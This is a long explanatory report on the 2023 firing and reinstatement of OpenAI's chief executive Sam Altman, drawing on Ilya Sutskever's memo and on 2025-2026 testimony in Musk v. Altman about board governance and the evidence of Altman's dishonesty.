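# Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever: the 2023 firing, its reversal, and what came out later

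## The two founders and the board that could fire one of them

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and voted to remove him. Within days, nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Sutskever joined them in calling for Altman's return, and Altman got his job back. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence. His reasons for the vote came out later, when he testified in a lawsuit over OpenAI in October 2025 and again at trial in May 2026.

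### The chief executive and the chief scientist

Altman and Sutskever helped found OpenAI in 2015, alongside Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and to make sure everyone benefited from it. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

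Altman had run Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young start-ups, before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. He handled money, partners and politics, winning Microsoft's investment and testifying to Congress about AI. Sutskever's role was scientific. He and two others created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that turned the field toward neural networks, and he was working at Google when OpenAI's founders recruited him. Fortune (2023) quoted Musk calling that recruitment the key moment in the end of his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Although Sutskever was chief scientist, he seems not to have been running the research staff by 2023. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure, the board described Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as the leader of research, product and safety.

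By then Sutskever's own work had shifted to the dangers of what OpenAI was trying to build. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher, took charge of the new superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI smarter than people. They wrote in their announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could disempower humanity or even lead to its extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to steer such a system. Developers then relied on people to judge a model's answers, but people cannot reliably judge work they cannot follow. Sutskever and Leike proposed to build an AI roughly as capable as a human alignment researcher and give it much of the work. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date. The team lasted about half a year after the firing. In October 2023 Sutskever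 told MIT Technology Review that his new priority was keeping a superintelligence from going rogue, ahead of building the next model.

Sutskever's testimony only partly supports the idea that he turned on Altman over safety. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted creating safe AGI among such goals. He was referring mostly to how Altman treated his own executives. On this account, safety was at risk because a company led that way would struggle with any hard task.

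### How a nonprofit came to control a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its founders thought this would be enough because they expected AGI to be fairly cheap to develop. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, funders had committed $1 billion in 2015, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. By 2019 its leaders had realized that computing alone would cost far more than a nonprofit could easily raise, so they created a for-profit arm. Its investors could take profits up to a cap of 100 times their original stake.

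The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure, including the for-profit arm, and its duty was to the mission. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by campaigners against OpenAI's later restructuring, describes a legally enforceable duty to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 but had no seat on the board. The directors who did not work at OpenAI held no equity in it. At most large technology companies, founders have more power than the board. Meta's and Google's founders hold a special class of shares that gives them the final say over the board, as Newsday (2023) pointed out, but Altman had no such shares.

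OpenAI's board could fire the chief executive, as Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023) explained. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of directors could also add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. Wired reported that a majority could remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. A chief executive who also sat on the board could therefore lose both positions in a day, and the board did not have to explain itself to shareholders.

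Altman had publicly supported this arrangement, telling a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. At the 2026 trial, he gave the reason, saying that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

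The investors had more power in practice than on paper. Microsoft had no vote against the directors, but it could make their decision very damaging to OpenAI. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Fortune (2023) noted that Microsoft could withhold them.

In 2025, OpenAI announced a new corporate structure in which the nonprofit still controls the for-profit (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Firing the chief executive now takes the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which relied on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk.

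### Musk v. Altman

Most of what the public knows about Sutskever's side comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's founding mission. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted control of it, and left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by dropping the founding mission and profiting from doing so. He wanted both men removed, the for-profit dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself, that his donations had no conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late.

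A magistrate judge ruled that the firing was relevant to the case, so lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever closely about it at his deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that the nonprofit's own directors had found Altman dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers pressed Sutskever on how badly the directors had prepared. Sutskever's lawyers had marked the session highly confidential, but a long part of it is now public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

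Sutskever had financial reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He still held a stake in the company, which he valued at about $7 billion when he testified at the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His damaging sworn statements about Altman therefore deserve somewhat more weight than they would if they came from an enemy.

### Nine directors, then six

At the start of 2023 OpenAI had nine directors. Three worked there: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This report calls D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner the independent directors. The other three were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company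 Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all left during 2023. Hoffman went in March, Axios reported, because he wanted to invest in companies that might use OpenAI's software, and Hurd went to run for president. The New York Times later reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. The vacancies changed the sums:

| | Start of 2023 | November 2023 |
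|---|---|---|
| Directors | 9 | 6 |
| Votes needed for a majority | 5 | 4 |
| Sutskever and the three independent directors | 4 | 4 |

On the larger board, Sutskever and the three independent directors would have been one vote short of a majority and would have had to win over Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. The smaller board had six members, so their four votes were just enough to fire Altman. If any of the four had held back, the board would have split three against three and Altman would have stayed.

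At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey that described him as waiting until the board's dynamics would allow Altman's replacement. He agreed that this was correct. When Eddy asked which dynamics he meant, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He said this happened after several people left in quick succession, though he could no longer remember who. He had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", but would not call it planning because it had not seemed feasible until those departures.

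A year before the firing was November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the idea of removing Altman predates the superalignment team and most of the disputes of 2023. Bloomberg reported that Altman reduced Sutskever's role at the company in October 2023. That grievance may have made Sutskever more willing to act, but it came too late to have given him the idea.

Reuters opened its report of the trial with a stronger claim, that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. His deposition suggests that the collecting was less deliberate and took place in the autumn of 2023, since he said that he talked to the independent directors first and that they then asked him for supporting screenshots. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also describes him as thinking about his concerns for a year. He doesn't seem to have spent that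 year cultivating allies on the board. Before he raised Altman's management with Toner, he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023, and he saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met.

The board was small for a company that investors then valued at about $80 billion. Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, said at the time that companies of OpenAI's size and consequence usually have eight to fifteen directors, with more board experience than OpenAI's directors had. Sutskever later testified that the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

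### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a research paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The paper compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. It said that Anthropic, by delaying the release of its chatbot Claude, had avoided adding to the rush that ChatGPT had set off. The New York Times reported that Altman reproached Toner for the paper and then tried to push her off the board.

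Sutskever sympathized with Altman on this. He testified that he found the article strange and that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish it. He and Altman discussed whether the board should ask Toner to leave, and he supported the idea "at least at one point". In mid-November, he voted with Toner to remove Altman.

Sutskever could have lost the majority he had been waiting for if Toner had left. He could still have removed Altman with D'Angelo and McCauley, since three votes would have been enough on a board of five. But Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would also have had the three votes needed to fill her seat. If the new director had been a friend of Altman's, Sutskever would have been back to three votes out of six. Altman could not expel Toner with only the votes of the directors who were employees. He needed four votes, which meant Sutskever's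 and at least one independent director's.

It seems more likely that Sutskever meant it when he agreed with Altman about Toner than that he was hiding his own intentions. He has not said he was hiding them, and he repeated his low opinion of the article two years later, when he had nothing left to hide. He seems not to have decided yet to act against Altman, or to work with Toner in doing so.

In video testimony at the trial, which Ortutay and O'Brien reported, Toner said that a starting point for the decision to oust Altman came when Sutskever eventually contacted her to confide some of his concerns. The directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and Toner described no single offence. The directors needed examples to act on the pattern, so they asked Sutskever to supply them.

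## The memo: what it alleged and how well it stands up

The request for examples most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with the 52-page memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he meant it to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before the directors got it.

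Reuters reported that Sutskever spent a year gathering evidence, but also that he prepared the memo at the board's request, so the year is probably how long he had been considering Altman's removal. According to a CNN report carried in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), he gathered evidence for months. Sutskever could not remember when the directors asked him for the memo. Some of the incidents in it were years old by then, which may be why it looks like the product of a long investigation.

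Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the directors. Sutskever answered "Termination" when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman and sent it to the board. Much less of it is public. Molo complained at the deposition that he had only just learned of it, and Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, replied that Musk's team had known about it for some time and had never asked for it. She also wanted the other lawyers to return their copies of the Altman memo within days. Much of what the public knows of its text therefore comes from passages lawyers read aloud.

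### The charges

On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that he also accused Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. The rest of the memo gave examples.

The memo's example most closely related to safety involved GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model announced in November 2023. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. Sutskever titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. If the charge was true, Altman had falsely claimed that a lawyer approved skipping a safety check.

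Another section, "Pitting People Against Each Other", covered events before Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Sutskever wrote that Altman had set Daniela Amodei against Murati, a claim he got from Murati. He also wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and that Altman had not taken a firm position. Sutskever listed himself alongside Brockman as a party to that quarrel, although he testified that he did not know Dario Amodei's exact conditions. He felt they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This complaint is about indecision, which can do a company a lot of harm but is not dishonesty.

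The memo also covered a dispute involving Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied, had undermined both him and Murati, and had pitted Pachocki against him. Asked at the deposition what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether he perceived that as lying. Agnolucci objected that the questions were close to harassment, and Sutskever never answered. Sutskever was better placed to make this charge than any of the others because he knew what Altman had told him, though he presumably relied on Pachocki or someone else for what Altman had told Pachocki.

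Sutskever also wrote that Altman had lost his job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour, including creating chaos and pitting people against each other. This made the trouble at OpenAI look like part of a longer history, but the claim was third-hand. Murati had told Sutskever about a conversation she had with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer.

### OpenAI's lawyer tests the evidence

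On October 1, 2025, Eddy went through the memo with Sutskever and asked where its claims came from and whether he had checked them. The table lists four claims that reached him through Murati and, for each, someone else he could have asked.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who else he could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied about Kwon's view of the safety review | Murati | Kwon |
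| Altman lost his job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour | Murati, citing Lightcap | Lightcap |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |

Sutskever had not checked with any of the people in the last column. When Eddy asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". He did not cite the need for secrecy, which would have been a better excuse because Kwon, Lightcap and Brockman all worked closely with Altman and any of them might have warned him.

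In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including the OpenAI researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he did not know whether anyone had talked to them, and that he had never discussed it with the other directors. He had also named Peter Welinder, another OpenAI employee, as a witness, but as far as he knew, nobody on the board spoke to Welinder. Sutskever therefore wanted Altman fired without knowing whether the directors had followed up any of the leads he gave them.

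Sutskever's most damaging admission was about GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." At the time, he had thought he knew from second-hand knowledge, which he now considered "an invitation for further investigation".

Yet when Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. The two answers are compatible, because Sutskever was admitting that he had not done enough to establish the charge, and he still had no reason to think it false. Settling whether it was true required Murati's testimony, which the jury heard seven months later.

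### What the witnesses knew first-hand

In a video deposition played in court on May 6, 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (DSB). TechYes (2026) reported that a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered, "No." She had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). According to AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

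Murati's sworn testimony is much better evidence than Sutskever had, because she heard Altman's claim and asked Kwon about it herself. It does not quite prove that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon, and the account of what Kwon thought comes from Murati. But it supports the memo's central factual claim, that Altman told her something about the lawyers' view that Kwon did not confirm.

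Her testimony also undercuts part of Musk's case. Molo asked David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. If Murati did put the model through the DSB, the first assumption is wrong, but the second, about what Altman told people, is unaffected.

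Murati's broader view of Altman's management was close to Sutskever's. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This complaint resembles what Sutskever said about himself and Pachocki. Murati also testified that Altman had pitted executives against one another and undermined her in her job.

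Murati had complained to Altman well before the memo. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, described a document dated September 30, 2022, which Murati apparently shared with him directly. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and she asked him to raise his concerns with her directly because hearing them from others undermined the company's leadership. The document makes it harder to argue that she invented her grievances in the autumn of 2023 to help remove him. However, in the passages Field quoted, she complained about bad management and did not accuse Altman of lying.

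Although Murati was the main source for the memo, and Sutskever was using her material to seek Altman's removal, she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and that her criticism was "completely management related". After the firing she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. But Sutskever told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters. Perhaps she talked about it without wanting it, or changed her mind when she saw what the firing was doing to the company.

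The directors did not rely entirely on Sutskever's retelling of what Murati knew. In March 2024, Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that Murati had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Toner testified that the directors' conversations with Murati were a significant factor in their decision. That answers some of Eddy's criticism, since the directors heard from the main source directly. But when Murati told them something that was also in the memo, it was often not independent confirmation, because the memo had relied on her too.

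Toner and McCauley did know first-hand how Altman dealt with the board. Toner spoke of deceit and of his resistance to oversight and "manipulation" of board processes. McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," and described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from his behaviour. She also said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty, but that account was second-hand.

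Some of the board's complaints did not involve Murati. Field lists Altman's ownership stake in OpenAI's start-up fund and the release of ChatGPT among the subjects on which he had allegedly lied or left things out. Shivon Zilis, who was still a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account fits what Toner and McCauley said about oversight.

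Piedmont Exedra reported that the board relied on the memo "in part" when it voted. This seems right, because the memo added examples from inside the company to doubts that the directors already had from their own dealings with Altman. If they had discarded everything in it that Sutskever could not vouch for, they would have lost the stories about Y Combinator and about Brockman and Stripe, which they should have discarded on the evidence given at the deposition. They would still have had those doubts, what Murati told them, and Sutskever's own experience of the Pachocki dispute.

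### Altman's answers

Molo began his cross-examination of Altman on May 12, 2026 by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes," Harrison Dupré reported in *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. Molo told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government. Asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he had not heard her testimony.

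He was more direct about the board. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He criticized how the directors had handled his removal and called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal", as Wang reported. His defence rests on intent, where the evidence against him is weakest. Murati could testify that Altman's account did not match Kwon's, and Sutskever that Altman had told him one thing and Pachocki another, but neither could show what Altman was thinking. A misunderstanding could easily explain one mismatch, but it is a less convincing explanation when several people who worked with him in different roles describe the same habit. The directors were relying on those similar accounts when they spoke of a pattern.

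A less flattering explanation for the memo is that Sutskever resented Pachocki's rise at OpenAI. There is some circumstantial support for this. Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him, and Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's role had been reduced, although his doubts about Altman predated the cut. Resentment might help explain why he believed everything Murati told him and checked so little of it, but it has no bearing on whether she was telling the truth about Kwon, or on what Toner and McCauley saw on the board.

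### The verdict

*Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) described how Musk's lawyers had used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. But the jurors did not have to decide which of these people to believe, because OpenAI also had a defence based on timing. It argued that any harm to Musk had taken place before 2021, according to The American Bazaar. The time limit was three years, and Musk did not sue until 2024.

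On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, Michigan Public reported. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and did not decide the allegations themselves. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of lying nor supports the memo.

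Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His chances look poor. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such findings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance". Even if Musk won, the courts would return to his claims about OpenAI's charitable mission, and Altman's honesty with his executives would still be a side issue.

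## Five days in November 2023: the firing and why Sutskever reversed himself

Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to fire Altman, the smallest possible majority on a board of six. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article, dates the vote to Thursday, November 16, 2023, the day before the announcement. The directors named Murati, the memo's main source, interim chief executive.

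### Friday: "not consistently candid"

On Friday Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when he joined a video call with the board. Sutskever told him he was fired and the announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that retells Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Within half an hour Sutskever had also called Brockman. The board had removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned that day, and Pachocki and two other senior researchers followed.

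In its public statement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. The wording was milder than the memo's "consistent pattern of lying", but serious enough to make people wonder what Altman had hidden. On Saturday, OpenAI's management ruled out "malfeasance" in an internal message obtained by Axios. Staff learned from this that Altman had not committed a financial crime, but the message left the reason for his firing unexplained.

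Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting on Friday afternoon. The Information reported that employees asked him whether the firing was a coup or a hostile takeover. He disagreed, and said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When someone asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded there was something "not ideal" about it. So he already had some doubts about the method on the first day.

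Sutskever had badly misjudged how the staff would react. The Wall Street Journal later wrote that he had expected them to cheer. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he denied this but said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". Time reported that the directors had prepared for pressure from investors and the press, and had some reason to expect the executives' support, because executives had complained to them about Altman. But Murati, the most important of the executives who had complained, later testified that she had not wanted him gone.

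### The weekend: pressure on the board

At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign, or watch the executive team quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The directors still gave no specifics. They may have been protecting Murati, even though she was by then demanding an explanation, because many of the details in the memo would have pointed straight to her.

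Microsoft got little notice of the firing and no more explanation than the staff did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had assumed "some jealousies or communications or what have you", The American Bazaar reported. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city". He was also very worried that employees would leave en masse, which would have hurt Microsoft too. According to Wang, Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI while preparing to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary. But Microsoft's readiness to take in the staff had much the same effect as a demand, because the directors could no longer assume that people who threatened to quit had nowhere to go.

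Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. The Information later reported that the sale would go ahead after Altman's return. The sale gave employees who held shares a reason to want him back whatever they thought of his honesty, so their support for him is weak evidence about whether the memo was right.

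By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported that they had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but then missed the deadline.

### Toner's remark and the Anthropic talks

At a meeting after the firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and that he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Staff also complained about the remark in their letter the following Monday, so Sutskever is not the only source for it, though they attributed it to the board as a whole.

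Toner's reasoning has a basis in OpenAI's documents. In its 2018 charter, the nonprofit even promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. A director of such an organization can consistently hold that the mission matters more than the company. Toner's argument was still a disastrous one to make to executives trying to save their workplace. She evidently didn't intend to destroy OpenAI, since she told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the directors had fired Altman to strengthen it and make it better able to achieve its mission.

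Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which OpenAI's destruction would fit its mission, "but at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me".

Sutskever testified that on Saturday or possibly Sunday of that same weekend, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would take over the leadership. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He recalled that the Anthropic side was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. He did not know what the obstacles were.

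Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger. Asked why, he said only that he really did not want it. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and recalled Toner as the most supportive, although he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger. At the trial, Reuters reported, he confirmed that the talks had taken place and said he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

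Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had started the talks. News reports from November 2023 said the board had approached Dario Amodei, who turned it down. Those reports could also fit a polite call in which Anthropic's leaders expressed interest and then listed reasons it would not work, but they make the leaders sound less eager than Sutskever did.

Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, seems to have wanted the episode to reflect badly on Toner. Shortly before raising it, she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and about its link to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association. These connections might explain why Toner had Anthropic's leaders in mind as replacements, but they aren't evidence that she voted to fire Altman to help them. The simpler explanation is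 that OpenAI was in revolt and had no permanent chief executive, and both Amodeis had held senior jobs there.

### Sunday and Monday: Sutskever changes sides

On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati was trying to rehire them both. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night, The Information reported, Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return.

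Early on Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. Employees then circulated a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it, roughly 97 percent. Murati was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志.

Sutskever signed as well, about half a day after announcing that Altman was gone. He was now demanding Altman's return and his own resignation from the board. He also apologized on X, writing, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," and said that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) had reported his change of side in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* by 10:45 that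 morning, New York time.

Sutskever may have reversed himself so quickly partly because he had missed much of what was going on. According to Reuters, he testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. Once he learned of it, the threat to the company would have looked much more real than it had on Saturday.

After Sutskever switched sides, the three independent directors could still outvote him, because Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board. But Sutskever was the co-founder who had written the memo, and the only remaining director who worked at the company. Once he had publicly regretted the decision, it would have been very hard for the others to keep defending it.

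### What "Hail Mary" referred to

At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever used the phrase "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Reports differ on which decision he meant. Wang placed the phrase beside his year of concerns about Altman, so it reads as if he meant the firing. Piedmont Exedra, which covered this part of his testimony more fully, reported it as his answer when asked why he had reversed himself.

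The second reading is almost certainly right. Other reporters gave the same explanation for the reversal. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) quotes him as saying of his support for reinstatement, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Fortune (2026) also reported that he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. The phrase also fits Monday much better than Friday, because he had gone into the firing expecting the staff not to care much and would have had no reason to see it as a desperate last attempt.

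The collapse Sutskever feared was not certain, because signing a letter is easier than leaving a job, and some employees may have signed because everyone around them had. But Microsoft's offer made the threat much easier to carry out, and several senior people had already left. Murati agreed with Sutskever, telling a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have broken up if Altman had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on her remarks. Both were defending their own decisions, though, and Murati had helped to create the danger she described. The same report quotes sworn testimony in which Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing that she was the one who decided it.

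Molo, Musk's lawyer, looked for a financial motive by asking Sutskever whether he had been concerned, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing his equity in OpenAI. Sutskever said he had not. This only partly answers the question of motive, because by his own account he did not yet know how much trouble the company was in, and he changed sides on Monday. Sutskever's lawyer would not let him say what the stake was worth at the time. Still, holding that stake had not stopped him from writing the memo or voting to fire Altman.

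### What he regretted

Sutskever's apology didn't make clear what he regretted. It could have been his judgement of Altman, the way the board carried out the firing, or the firing's effect on OpenAI. News reports often don't distinguish between these. CNN, for instance, reported in its account of the trial that he voted for Altman's return "saying he regretted the decision".

Sutskever's own words best support the explanation that he regretted the consequences of the firing. In his apology, he spoke of harm to OpenAI and of reuniting the company, and he did not retract anything he had said about Altman. He gave the same reason under oath in court two and a half years later, when he had left OpenAI and no longer needed to calm its staff.

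He criticized the process too, but mostly later. When Eddy asked him to assess it, he said, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," and he blamed the board's inexperience. Although he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, the board had no adequate plan for explaining the firing to staff or for keeping Microsoft and the executives on its side. His answer is rather easy on himself, since he had been a director longer than Toner or McCauley, knew the employees far better than they did, and had made the unchecked claims in the memo. He came closer to admitting a personal mistake when he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

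There is very little sign that Sutskever changed his mind about Altman, whose conduct he was still criticizing at the trial. His opinion of the alternatives may have changed. He said at the deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that picking such a person is "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for "someone who would be described as a saint" to get there. Someone who believes this might see less point in removing Altman, even if they think no better of him.

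When Sutskever supported Altman's return, he was probably choosing between two outcomes he disliked. Either Altman would be back in charge, or most of OpenAI's staff would move to Microsoft, where Altman would lead much the same people without a nonprofit board above him. That would explain Sutskever's reversal even if every charge in the memo was true.

When the deal was done, Sutskever posted that no sentence in any language could convey how happy he was. Mollman (2023) reported that Musk was meanwhile asking what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman. Sutskever gave no detailed public answer until the lawsuit.

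### The terms of Altman's return

OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday, November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday. Sutskever voted for the reinstatement. He, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat.

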